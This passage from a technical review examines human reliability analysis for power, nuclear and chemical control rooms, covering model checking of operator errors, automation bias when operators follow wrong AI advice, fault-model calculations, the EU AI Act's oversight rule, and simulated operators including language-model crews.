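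Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, added error probabilities from an existing HRA method. Their test case was a cash machine that returns the customer's card only after giving out the money. The model predicted that customers would leave the card behind 4.5 percent of the time, close to the rate of about 5 percent found in earlier experiments on similar errors. A single match is weak evidence that the method is accurate, especially since the researchers thought their predictions generally seemed high.

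The full search ran out of memory after more than 24 hours, even for this simple machine. The researchers instead simulated 25,000 random runs, which took 37 seconds but could not guarantee that every sequence was covered. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would have only a 22 percent chance of appearing in 25,000. Sampling is therefore good at finding common errors such as forgotten bank cards, but it is likely to miss the rare failures that matter most in a nuclear plant.

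### The gap in infrastructure control

A limited search found no study that applies this method to the control of a power grid, nuclear plant or water system. The 2019 paper mentions energy systems only as a future application. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a review of related techniques, lists studies of human behaviour in a pharmacy, air traffic control, drone operation and driver assistance.

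The nearest recent work on infrastructure is *InSight-R* (2025), which uses a graph of the interface to look for human failure events in nuclear control rooms. *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (Quamara and Viganò, 2025) applies a method closer to Bolton's to a less critical system, an AI-driven reception kiosk for the Rome headquarters of Italy's postal service. Its program skips, adds, replaces or reorders steps in the visitor's procedure, then checks for security failures, such as a visitor obtaining an entry code without verifying their identity.

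Infrastructure would be harder to model than a cash machine or a pump. Voltage, temperature and pressure vary continuously, and model checking can handle only about half a dozen continuous variables, according to the review by Bolton and colleagues. An analyst would probably have to reduce each quantity to a few levels, such as low, normal and high, and could lose the detail that causes an accident. In the 2012 method, the search also abandons any sequence in which the task model has no next step. Real operators would improvise at that point, and serious accidents often put them in situations their procedures do not cover.

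By setting the limit on operator errors to zero, a designer could check whether the system can fail even when operators follow procedure. Suppose a model of FirstEnergy's control room had allowed the alarms to stop without notice, and its operators had been instructed to act only when an alarm appeared. The model checker could then have found a blackout in which the operators followed their instructions exactly.

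## Operators who are advised by AI

The alarms that failed in FirstEnergy's control room could mislead operators only by staying silent. An AI adviser can also recommend the wrong action. Both failures are dangerous because of automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) explains that this bias can cause errors of omission, when the system gives no prompt, and errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice despite contrary evidence. Stein cites a systematic review that found the bias in many fields, even among people who knew the system was imperfect.

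An adviser that is usually right may still prevent more errors than it causes. To find out whether it does, a designer needs to know how operators respond to both good and bad advice. Most of the recent control room experiments have tested only good advice.

### Good advice in a simulated chemical plant

One of the more detailed experiments took place at the Politecnico di Torino, on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and an unprioritised alarm list. The second had prioritised alarms, and the third also had procedures on screen. The fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser, so comparing it with the third isolates the effect of the AI.

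Each participant had an hour of training and then an hour to handle three emergencies. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the participant had to reduce the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure. In the third and hardest, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms. The participant could not repair it from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator fixed the fault.

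The adviser had two parts. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge predicted the failure and identified its root cause, even before the alarm. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, supplied the exact value to enter in the controller. The participant clicked a button to accept a suggestion and then carried it out by hand.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups, 47 participants in all, with and without AI decision support. The group with AI reacted sooner, recovered faster, set the controls more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported less workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do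 next, although the paper's abstract lists increased awareness among the benefits.

For a fault model, the consequences of a response matter more than its speed, because a faster response reduces risk only if crews would otherwise have run out of time. The comparison also uses normalised averages instead of error counts, so an analyst cannot derive a human error probability from it. A 2012 study by Hsieh and colleagues, cited by Abbas and colleagues, is more useful here because it measured errors. In that study, 32 graduate students used a tool for identifying the right procedure in abnormal nuclear plant conditions, and it reduced their errors by 25 percent.

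Some participants in the Torino experiment ignored good advice from the AI. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several did not notice the AI's suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps while using them. Many relied on the on-screen procedures instead. Others turned to the AI only when they realised that they had no time for the full procedure. Some tried to follow both, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The experiment cannot show how people respond to wrong advice, because the researchers designed the scenarios so that the AI's suggestions were optimal.

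### A grid adviser in a working control room

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, already uses an AI tool called GridOptions to advise operators in its control room. The tool checks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion, which occurs when lines would have to carry too much power, and proposes ways to relieve it, such as switching connections inside a substation. The operator sees several options, with evidence for and against each, and makes every decision.

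Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested an AI-based decision-support tool with all eight senior operators who use it, as reported in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four without help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Three operators also completed questionnaires on workload and usability, and rated the workload as practically nil. The researchers had picked two of these three for their excellent results on the tasks.

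This shows that operators can use the tool, but not that it helps them choose better actions, since nobody did the same work without it. The tests also included no case in which the AI offered a poor solution, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a more stressful situation might give different results.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on sessions in which TenneT's operators thought aloud while they worked. The sessions showed that time pressure rises as an event approaches, while uncertainty about the forecast falls. A day ahead, an operator has time to compare plans, but the forecasts behind them are uncertain. After an unplanned outage, the forecast hardly matters, but the operator has only minutes to act. For that case, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator narrow the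 search to one region, let the AI find a plan in under five minutes, and adopt it with little further interpretation. An analyst should expect operators to catch fewer mistakes in such advice than in a day-ahead plan, and should use a different probability of catching a mistake in each case.

The EU research project AI4REALNET, which supported the GridOptions study, has been preparing broader trials on simulators of power grids, railways and air traffic control. According to CORDIS's summary, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, by September 2025 the project had defined 12 test scenarios, 62 performance indicators, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. It had also written programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks, to test how well the AI performs under them. The summary includes no results on how operators perform. The simulated failures are likely to produce wrong advice,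 so they would be a good opportunity to measure operators' performance.

### What happens when the advice is bad

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes an experiment in which the university's researchers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods deliberately varied how good the AI was. They gave ten patient cases each to 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who rated how concerned they were that each patient would need emergency care. Depending on the experimental condition, participants had no AI help, an AI prediction of the risk as a percentage, AI notes on the relevant data, or both.

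AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports the size of the effect. Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages express the change in participants' concern ratings as a share of the gap between unaided participants' ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients. For example, if unaided participants rated emergencies at 7 and other patients at 3, a loss of 100 percent would lower an emergency to 3, the same rating as a non-emergency. The notes made little difference once a prediction was on the screen.

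The algorithm did badly on some cases that unaided participants found easy, and its misleading predictions led people to misjudge those cases instead of overruling it. The study is weak evidence about control rooms, because its participants were mostly undergraduates, they gave ratings instead of taking action, and with ten cases each they had little chance to learn where the algorithm was weak.

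Other medical studies had similar results. Stein reports a randomised study across 13 US states in which accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. With effects of this size, AI would improve average accuracy if fewer than about one case in five came with biased advice. Other clinical studies in Stein's review found that people abandoned correct answers after receiving automated advice at rates of 6 to 11 percent.

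The closest evidence on working operators comes from aviation. Stein reports that pilots in cockpit simulators followed incorrect automated recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not. Asking operators whether they would trust a doubtful recommendation is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they respond to one.

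| Research | Participants | Working operators? | Wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde plant (Abbas and colleagues) | 47 chemical engineering students | No | No |
| GridOptions (Viebahn and colleagues) | 8 senior grid operators | Yes | No |
| Patient monitoring (Ohio State University) | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | Only the 12 nurses | Yes |
| Cockpit simulators (reviewed by Stein) | Pilots | Yes | Yes |

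None of this research shows how often grid or plant operators accept wrong advice from an AI. For now, modellers have to assume a rate and report how much their results depend on it.

### Three new human failure events

An analyst can add the adviser to a fault model through three human failure events:

- **Following wrong advice.** The adviser recommends a wrong action and the operator takes it.
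- **Rejecting right advice.** The adviser recommends the right action, but the operator does something else or carries it out badly.
- **Missing what the adviser did not flag.** The adviser gives no warning, and the operator takes this as a sign that all is well.

Let w be the probability that the adviser gives wrong advice in an emergency, and s the probability that it gives none. The operator follows wrong advice with probability a, misses an unflagged problem with probability m, and spoils right advice with probability r. The probability of failure is then

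P = w × a + s × m + (1 − w − s) × r.

Suppose that an unaided operator takes the wrong action in 5 percent of emergencies, and that an AI adviser always recommends an action and is wrong in 2 percent. A designer who treats the two as independent checks would multiply these rates and estimate that the advised operator takes the wrong action in 0.1 percent of emergencies. This estimate assumes that the operator's errors are unrelated to the adviser's, and that the operator can tell which of them is right whenever they disagree.

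Suppose instead that operators accept 40 percent of wrong advice and spoil 0.5 percent of right advice. The probability of failure becomes

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0129,

or about 1.3 percent. This is thirteen times the figure for independent checks, but still well below the 5 percent for an operator working alone. The formula assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then finds the right action. If such operators still go wrong 5 percent of the time, the total rises only to 1.35 percent.

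With these hypothetical numbers, even an operator who accepted every piece of wrong advice would fail only 2.5 percent of the time, half as often as one with no adviser. Rejecting right advice can do as much damage as accepting wrong advice, because the adviser is right much more often than it is wrong. If operators turned more than about 1.2 percent of right advice into failures, they would make the system less reliable than the adviser alone. Some Torino participants abandoned good suggestions, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

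Operators cannot avoid both errors by trusting only advice that looks sensible. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study that included deliberately unsafe recommendations, explains why. Some of these systems are meant to improve on current practice, so their best advice will sometimes differ from what an expert would do. If the system gives no reasons, the operator may be unable to tell whether an unusual recommendation is an improvement or a dangerous mistake.

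Missing warnings change the result in a similar way. If they make up half of the adviser's errors, and operators miss 60 percent of the problems it does not flag, the total rises from 1.3 to 1.5 percent. Operators might miss even more in practice, since wrong advice at least gives them something to question.

The formula covers only emergencies in which the operator has to act. Wrong advice can also cause an emergency, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 routine recommendations a year and one in 1,000 is harmful. If operators accept 40 percent of the harmful ones, they will cause an emergency about every two and a half years. An analyst should list these emergencies among the initiating events, because a model that includes the adviser only as help in responding to accidents would leave them out.

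### Shared data, growing trust and fading skill

The basic calculation keeps each term fixed. In practice, the terms depend on each other and change over time. The table shows three hypothetical changes to the basic case, each made separately.

| Change | Calculation | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.005 | 1.3% |
| Half of the wrong advice comes from a bad sensor that also feeds the operator's display, and operators accept 95% of it | 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.005 | 1.8% |
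| Operators trust the adviser more, accepting 80% of wrong advice and spoiling only 0.1% of right advice | 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.001 | 1.7% |
| The adviser is unavailable in 20% of emergencies, and operators who have lost practice then fail 15% of the time | 0.80 × 0.0129 + 0.20 × 0.15 | 4.0% |

If the adviser and the operator rely on the same sensor, a false reading affects both, so the adviser adds no protection when that sensor is wrong, as with the automatic trip in the small hypothetical plant. The adviser may also make the operator more confident in the false reading. Giving the adviser a separate sensor would help, provided the screen shows the operator when the two readings differ.

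Operators who trust the adviser more spoil less of its good advice but accept more of its bad advice. In the table, the harm outweighs the benefit. But if the adviser were wrong in only 0.5 percent of emergencies, the same change in behaviour would reduce the failure probability from 0.7 to 0.5 percent. With these figures, more trust helps if the adviser's error rate is below about 1 percent.

Operators mostly form their trust during routine work, when the adviser is nearly always right, and then rely on it in emergencies that it may handle less well. Stein calls one version of this "learned carelessness" and gives the example of an aid that is 95 percent accurate, whose most serious failures may come after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. An hour-long experiment, as in Torino, is too short to show this.

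Fading skill matters most when the adviser stops working. If the operators in the table had kept their original 5 percent error rate, the same outages would give a total of 2.0 percent instead of 4.0. Outages are also more likely during an emergency than on an ordinary day, because a fault in the plant's computers or instruments can disable the adviser too. The rise to a 15 percent error rate is an assumption. Stein expects people to lose skills they do not use, but gives no rate for control rooms.

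The adviser's 2 percent error rate is an average, and the rate could be much higher in a kind of emergency that its developers did not foresee. If operators still accept 40 percent of wrong advice and would fail 5 percent of the time alone, the adviser does more harm than good once it is wrong in about 11 percent of cases. If the emergency is also hard for people, and they would fail 20 percent of the time alone, this threshold rises to 49 percent. A recent simulation, *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, studies such thresholds using data on how far people rely on AI. For a fault model, the designer should estimate the thresholds separately for each type of accident, since an adviser that helps on average may be harmful in the rare accidents that account for most of the risk.

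### Fitting an adviser into existing methods

Most methods of human reliability analysis do not account for an AI adviser. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest several existing factors that could cover it. In SPAR-H, the method behind the grid models, the factor for displays and controls already includes the adequacy of software. An analyst could also count the adviser under task complexity or operator training. The teamwork factor might fit if people start treating AI more like a colleague. Skogstad and colleagues warn that nobody chose the values of these factors with AI in mind, and they would prefer new factors designed for AI.

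The SPAR-H factor for displays shows how an analyst could go wrong. Good displays halve the error probability, so an analyst who gives a useful adviser this rating would lower the base probability of a diagnosis error from 0.01 to 0.005. But if the adviser is wrong 2 percent of the time, and the analyst gives those cases the multiplier of 50 for misleading information, the total is

0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0149.

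The adviser now appears to make matters worse, since the probability without it was 0.01. A single multiplier hides this because it averages over good and bad advice. Analysing the two situations separately is safer, whichever method supplies the numbers.

ATHEANA, the method for finding situations that make wrong actions look right, already works this way. An analyst could treat wrong advice as one of those situations, estimate how often it arises and then estimate how often operators act on it. For the second estimate, SPAR-H gives a value of 0.5 for misleading information, and the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.3. The 40 percent in the illustration lies between them, but neither value comes from experiments with AI advisers.

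Some developers of these methods recognise the problem. In a presentation on their EMBRACE method, Kim and colleagues list trust and reliance among the human performance issues in computer-based control rooms.

An adviser that keeps learning is harder to model because, as Skogstad and colleagues point out, any analysis of its behaviour will soon be out of date. The operators change as well. As they rely on the AI more and understand the system less, they may still be responsible for a decision on paper but no longer able to notice when they should intervene. Skogstad and colleagues expect analysts to overestimate how well people who rarely do anything will perform when they must suddenly take over. At the very least, an analyst should repeat the estimates after each significant update to the AI, and again when operators have worked with it for a year or two.

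### Making operators think before they accept

Several proposed safeguards aim to reduce the 40 percent. For nuclear control rooms, Jung Sung Kang of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute recommends putting deliberate obstacles between the operator and the AI's conclusion (*A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs*). The main choice is when to show the conclusion. For example, the screen might withhold it until the operator has entered a diagnosis. The designer would then adjust the obstacle to the state of the plant, the complexity of the information and the time available.

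The argument for this proposal is that people check less once they have seen an answer. Kang cites recent studies in which AI users rarely compared the output with the original data and were confident even when they were wrong. But the proposal is a design principle, and Kang does not report a test of it. The Torino experiment gives a small reason for caution. Participants had to click a button to accept the adviser's suggestion, which added a step without making them check the evidence, and they often overlooked the button.

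Friction also takes time. Suppose it halves the acceptance of wrong advice, from 40 to 20 percent. In the basic case, this lowers the failure probability by 0.4 percentage points. But if the delay causes one crew in 200 to run out of time, it adds 0.5 points, and the friction does more harm than good. Friction is therefore better suited to TenneT's day-ahead planning than to an emergency with a few minutes to act.

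### Independent verification

Stein recommends that people verify the AI's output through a structured, independent process and regularly practise doing the work without it. These recommendations are for nuclear regulators who review safety documents and often have months to do so. A control room crew could check the AI's advice independently by having one member diagnose the fault from the instruments before seeing it.

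The benefit of a second check depends on whether the second person is independent. Suppose each person accepts 40 percent of wrong advice. If the second person checks independently, only 16 percent gets past both. If the second person has already seen the advice and the first operator's decision, THERP's high level of dependence may apply, in which case 28 percent gets past both.

Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but only having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. A second signature may therefore achieve little unless the second person has done separate work.

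The US Army's Patriot missile system shows how a human check can become a formality. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. Stein blames unwarranted trust in the classification, which crews had not been trained to verify. Stein also stresses that the conditions made verification difficult, so better instructions alone might not have been enough.

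### Explanations, options and practice with failures

The evidence so far is discouraging for designers who hope that an AI's explanations will help people notice its mistakes. In the US diagnostic study, biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy from their unaided level by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Ohio State study, notes on the relevant data did not protect people from a misleading prediction. In Torino, participants who found the AI easier to understand scored higher on situation awareness, but this is only a correlation, and the AI was never wrong.

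Another approach is to help the operator reason instead of offering a conclusion. GridOptions does this to some extent by giving evidence for and against several options. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a study in which 32 professional pilots decided where to divert a flight, with support in the form of recommendations and continuous help throughout the decision. The continuous help let pilots reason forward from the situation and think beyond the limits of the system. Combined with recommendations, it also made their decisions faster. Koster and colleagues believe that the evidence in GridOptions reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the TenneT user study could not confirm this because it included no bad options for operators to reject.

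Training has better support. Stein reports that pilots become less prone to automation bias when their training includes deliberate failures of the automation, and that this works better than warning them that failures are possible, though it does not eliminate the bias. Such exercises would also help operators keep the skills they need when the adviser is unavailable, and would give analysts data on how often people accept wrong advice.

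The Ohio State researchers propose testing people and AI together before deployment, with cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. They want separate results for each because an average can hide rare, severe failures. These results provide the numbers needed for the three failure events. The researchers admit that such testing is slow and expensive compared with testing the AI alone, and it cannot cover every situation. They developed the method they recommend, but the argument for separate results does not depend on using their version.

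### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias and mentions especially for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

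The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act originally applied Article 14 to these systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed that date to 2 December 2027.

Awareness is a modest safeguard, because people show automation bias even when they know the system is imperfect. The Ohio State researchers, writing in AI Frontiers, criticise Article 14 for requiring human oversight without examining how AI changes the decisions of the people who provide it. Article 14 does not set a maximum rate at which operators may accept wrong advice, and it does not specifically require testing them with wrong advice. The power to override that it requires is still valuable, because an operator who spotted wrong advice could otherwise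 do nothing about it.

The rule also may not cover some of the advisers described here. A tool that proposes ways to relieve tomorrow's congestion might not count as a safety component of the grid, and the critical infrastructure category does not include chemical plants like the one simulated in Torino.

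## Replacing the crew with a simulated operator

Real crews complete too few simulator exercises to measure how often rare errors happen. A program that simulates the operator could run thousands of exercises without taking up anyone's time.

Such a program alternates between two models, one of the plant and one of the operator. The simulated operator takes in the plant's readings, picks the next action and spends some time on it. The plant model then advances by that amount of time and responds to the action. Times and errors are partly random, so every run is different. The share of runs in which the operator fails is the estimated human error probability (HEP).

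In the small chemical plant, an operator who failed to stop the reaction in 500 of 10,000 runs would have an HEP of 0.05. With that many runs, chance would move the estimate by only about 0.004 either way. This margin covers only random variation in the simulation, and real crews may fail at a quite different rate. The simulation also carries delays forward, so an operator who starts one step late has less time for the next. An event tree can represent this only with extra branches.

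### HUNTER: following the procedure

HUNTER, from Idaho National Laboratory, is the simplest of the recent designs. As Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2022) explain in *Software Implementation and Demonstration of the Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology*, the analyst enters the plant's written procedure and divides each step into elementary tasks, such as reading an indicator or operating a control. Each type of task has a range of possible times and a base error probability. The virtual operator works through the steps in order, using the plant's readings to determine which step comes next. The readings can come from RELAP5-3D, a program that simulates heat and water flow in a reactor.

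The simulation represents stress and workload with the performance shaping factors of SPAR-H, but lets them change during a run. Stress builds up after its cause appears and lingers after the cause has gone, and fatigue grows with hours on duty. The version that Boring and colleagues tested in 2022 did not yet calculate these factors automatically or simulate decisions. It also used plant data recorded in earlier sessions with real crews instead of a live plant model.

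The test scenario was a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water from the reactor's circuit leak into the steam system. The virtual operator had to find out which steam generator was leaking. Boring and colleagues ran two versions 1,000 times each, a standard one and a complex one in which a second fault hides some of the signs. They compared the virtual operator's average times with those of 14 crews who had faced both versions in a simulator at Halden in Norway.

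In the standard version, the virtual operator took 391 seconds on average and the crews took 370. This is the best evidence for HUNTER, because Boring and colleagues built the model without using the Halden results. Its task times came from operators in Idaho's own simulator, some of whom were also handling a tube rupture, so the test shows that the times carry over to other crews but doesn't show that they carry over to other accidents. The crews' average is also approximate, because Boring and colleagues calculated it by subtracting "about 10 minutes" of later work from an average of 970 seconds. An error of half a minute in that estimate would be larger than the 21-second difference between the virtual operator and the crews.

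The simulated time for the complex version, 951 seconds against the crews' 894, is hardly a prediction. Boring and colleagues represented complexity by multiplying the time for every task by 2.416, the ratio of the Halden crews' own times in the two versions (894 / 370). Multiplying the simulated time for the standard version, 391 seconds, by 2.416 gives 945 without simulating the complex version. The model is about 6 percent too slow in the complex version because it was about 6 percent too slow in the standard one. When Boring and colleagues used a ratio of 1.664, taken from a longer part of the Halden exercise, the simulated average was 655 seconds, 27 percent too short.

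A multiplier for complexity may adjust task times in the wrong direction. In two later tasks, cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure, the Halden crews were about a fifth faster in the complex version. Some crews in the standard version had accidentally triggered an automatic system and lost time dealing with it. HUNTER represented complexity as slower work on the same steps, but crews in the two versions were doing different steps.

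The test produced no error probability. The virtual operator could fail only by being slow, and Boring and colleagues had no settled way to combine the error probabilities of many small tasks into one for a human failure event. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program has since published the *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER 3.0) User Guide* (2024), which covers a third version. The same programme's *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* mentions calibration with simulator data and a link to risk assessment software. *Rancor-HUNTER* describes using data from Rancor, the simplified plant simulator, to predict operators' performance with new procedures. Rancor overstates some error rates and understates others, so a virtual operator calibrated on it would have the same distortions unless the analyst corrected for them.

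### COGMIF: simulating memory

HUNTER uses measured task times and does not model the thinking behind them. COGMIF, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, instead uses ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a general model of human thinking that psychologists have developed over several decades. ACT-R has a memory for facts and a set of if-then rules, such as "if an alarm sounds, look at the alarm list", and it assigns a time to each glance, recollection and key press. In *A Cognitive-Mechanistic Human Reliability Analysis Framework*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote such rules for operators of a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. The rules cover hearing an alert, replying aloud, finding a reading, making a decision, pressing a button and switching procedures.

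Errors arise in ACT-R because memory is unreliable. Each fact has a level of activation, to which the model adds random noise. If the total is below a threshold, the simulated operator cannot recall the fact in time and makes an error of omission. The operator may also recall a similar fact that is more active, such as the limit for a different pump, and make an error of commission. A heavy workload can be modelled as a drop in activation. Suppose a fact's activation is normally two standard deviations of noise above the threshold, so that the operator forgets it 2.3 percent of the time. If a heavy memory load lowered it to one standard deviation, the operator would forget it 16 percent of the time.

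This explains error better than a multiplier does, but COGMIF's published error probabilities don't use it. They follow the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method. Xiao and colleagues took the probability of a cognitive failure (Pc) from that method's ordinary worksheets and used the simulation only for the probability of running out of time (Pt).

ACT-R models take a lot of work to build and run, so the researchers enlarged their data with TimeGAN, a generative network. One part of the network produces artificial series of times, and another learns to distinguish them from the originals, which included 40 simulated trials. Training the two parts against each other improves the imitations.

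Three graduate students carried out the procedures on a full-size simulator of the control room to check the simulated times. The table shows the average time in seconds for three procedures over five trials, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Procedure | Students | ACT-R | TimeGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-0 | 5.37 (1.22) | 5.48 (0.12) | 5.48 (0.02) |
| E-1 | 5.77 (1.23) | 5.49 (0.11) | 5.49 (0.02) |
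| ES-1.2 | 17.35 (1.53) | 17.39 (0.21) | 17.36 (0.06) |

The averages agree well, but the simulated operator is far too consistent. For the first procedure, the students' times varied ten times as much as ACT-R's and about 60 times as much as TimeGAN's. Because TimeGAN learned from ACT-R's simulated trials, it could not restore the differences between people that ACT-R left out, and it lost some of the variation that ACT-R did produce. In a fault model, the slowest crews matter more than the average one. If the first procedure had a fixed limit of 8 seconds, the failure rate would be 1.6 percent based on the students' figures and practically zero based on ACT-R's.

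For E-0, Xiao and colleagues report a Pc of 0.0082 and a Pt of 0.0005, which combine to an HEP of 0.0087. The simulation therefore contributes about 6 percent of the total for E-0, and less than 2 percent of the 0.0063 HEP for E-1. They compared these HEPs with SPAR-H estimates of 0.0039 and 0.0014. SPAR-H also relies on expert judgement, so even close agreement would have been weak evidence about real operators. The students, who confirmed each action aloud with a supervisor as operators do, made too few mistakes to supply an error rate.

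The figures for ES-1.2 are unreliable. The main results give an HEP of 0.0087, but a later table gives 0.0039. The Pt of 0.0005 also doesn't follow from the published inputs. The operator has around 20 seconds and needs around 17, so with the stated variation, time would run out in about 18 percent of cases.

### TEAM-SimHRA: language models as a crew

HUNTER and COGMIF each simulated a single operator, but crews can also fail because nobody challenges a shared mistake. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used three agents based on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate the crews at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Each agent received a description of one crew member's knowledge, duties, rank and typical behaviour under stress, such as deferring to a superior or sticking to a diagnosis. The simulation therefore represents stress in words rather than as a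 number.

The simulation runs in rounds, each covering about ten minutes at Three Mile Island or two at Chernobyl. At the start of a round, the program announces what happened at the plant according to the historical record. The agents then speak in order of rank, each after reading everything said so far. Because the events are fixed in advance, nothing the agents do can change what happens at the plant.

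Afterwards, another language model reads the transcript and scores the crew on five measures: how long it took anyone to identify the right action or diagnosis, what share of procedural decisions were wrong, how far the crew suppressed dissent, whether pressure passed down the ranks, and how firmly the crew held to a wrong diagnosis. This scoring defines error as a pattern in a conversation, and none of the measures is a human error probability that an analyst could put into a fault tree.

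Xiao and colleagues compared the scores with historical accounts. Ten of 23 usable runs for Three Mile Island met all their criteria, as did ten of 19 for Chernobyl. All the others failed on the share of wrong decisions, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers attribute this to unstable scoring. In the Three Mile Island runs that met every criterion, the average delay was 135 minutes, compared with 138 in the real accident. The scoring model found complete suppression of dissent in all 42 usable runs.

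The match on delay is much less impressive given the moderator, another language model that reviews each round and sends hidden instructions to any agent whose behaviour departs from history. It corrects agents that start to recover too early, reason their way out of the wrong diagnosis or challenge a superior. In pilot runs without it, agents found the right diagnosis substantially earlier than the real crew did, so the 135-minute delay depends heavily on the moderator. All the usable runs fell between 130 and 140 minutes, a range no wider than a single round.

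The pilot runs are arguably the more useful result. Without correction, the language models were too good at diagnosis to simulate this crew realistically. An analyst who used them to estimate an HEP would probably get too low a figure, and the bias could grow as models improve. Xiao and colleagues hope instead that better models will keep to their roles with less supervision.

### NuHF-Claw: estimating error while the operator works

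A simulated operator can also run alongside a real one. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that continually estimates how likely the operator is to make an error and restricts an AI adviser accordingly.

The system first identifies what happened at the plant and translates the relevant procedure into a sequence of clicks on the control room's screens. An ACT-R model, coded by a language model, predicts how long the operator will need. Another program based on a language model rates the working conditions using IDHEAS-ECA and estimates the probability of a cognitive failure. A Bayesian network combines the predicted time and the failure probability into a single probability. If this is low, the AI may help with minor tasks, such as finding the right screen. If it is high, or the operator seems overloaded, the AI may only make suggestions, each of which the operator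 must approve, and explain the risk.

Rating the conditions takes up to 150 seconds. That is acceptable when a crew has 20 minutes to start feed and bleed, but the Iberian grid collapsed in much less time.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system with three graduate students who carried out a reactor shutdown on a full-scope simulator. They later mention six participants, which better fits their three hours of recordings, since each person spent 20 to 40 minutes. They report that the predicted times closely matched records of the participants' cursor movements and that the workload estimates matched questionnaires. The system rated one operator's workload at 56 out of 100 and the others' at 33 and 37.

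The test shows that the components can work together and predict how long a routine task takes, but not that the system prevents errors. Xiao and colleagues report no error probabilities from the sessions and no case in which the system withheld bad advice. The students also ticked off each action on a card, which eliminated errors of omission. The system has not yet been tried with working crews.

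Another weakness of the design is that its restrictions depend on how likely the operator is to make a mistake, although advice does harm only when both the operator and the adviser are wrong. The system also requires overloaded operators to check the AI's suggestions when they are least able to do so. A safer version would also estimate the adviser's chance of error.

### Getting out what went in

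One objection to all four systems is that they return what their developers put in. If an analyst gives a simulated operator an error probability of 0.05 and runs it 10,000 times, the resulting error rate will be about 0.05, and more runs will only bring it closer to that assumed value. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025), which presents a rival method, criticises HUNTER partly because its shaping factors rely on expert judgement. The objection is stronger against COGMIF's error probabilities, each of which comes almost entirely from a worksheet.

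With language models, it is harder to tell what information the simulation drew on. DeepSeek-V3.2 had very probably been trained on many accounts of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the agents had the names of the real crew members, so they could have been repeating a known story. The choice of accidents also matters, because both crews failed. A program whose crews always suppress dissent and never recover in time would match both accidents but would be useless for estimating how often crews fail.

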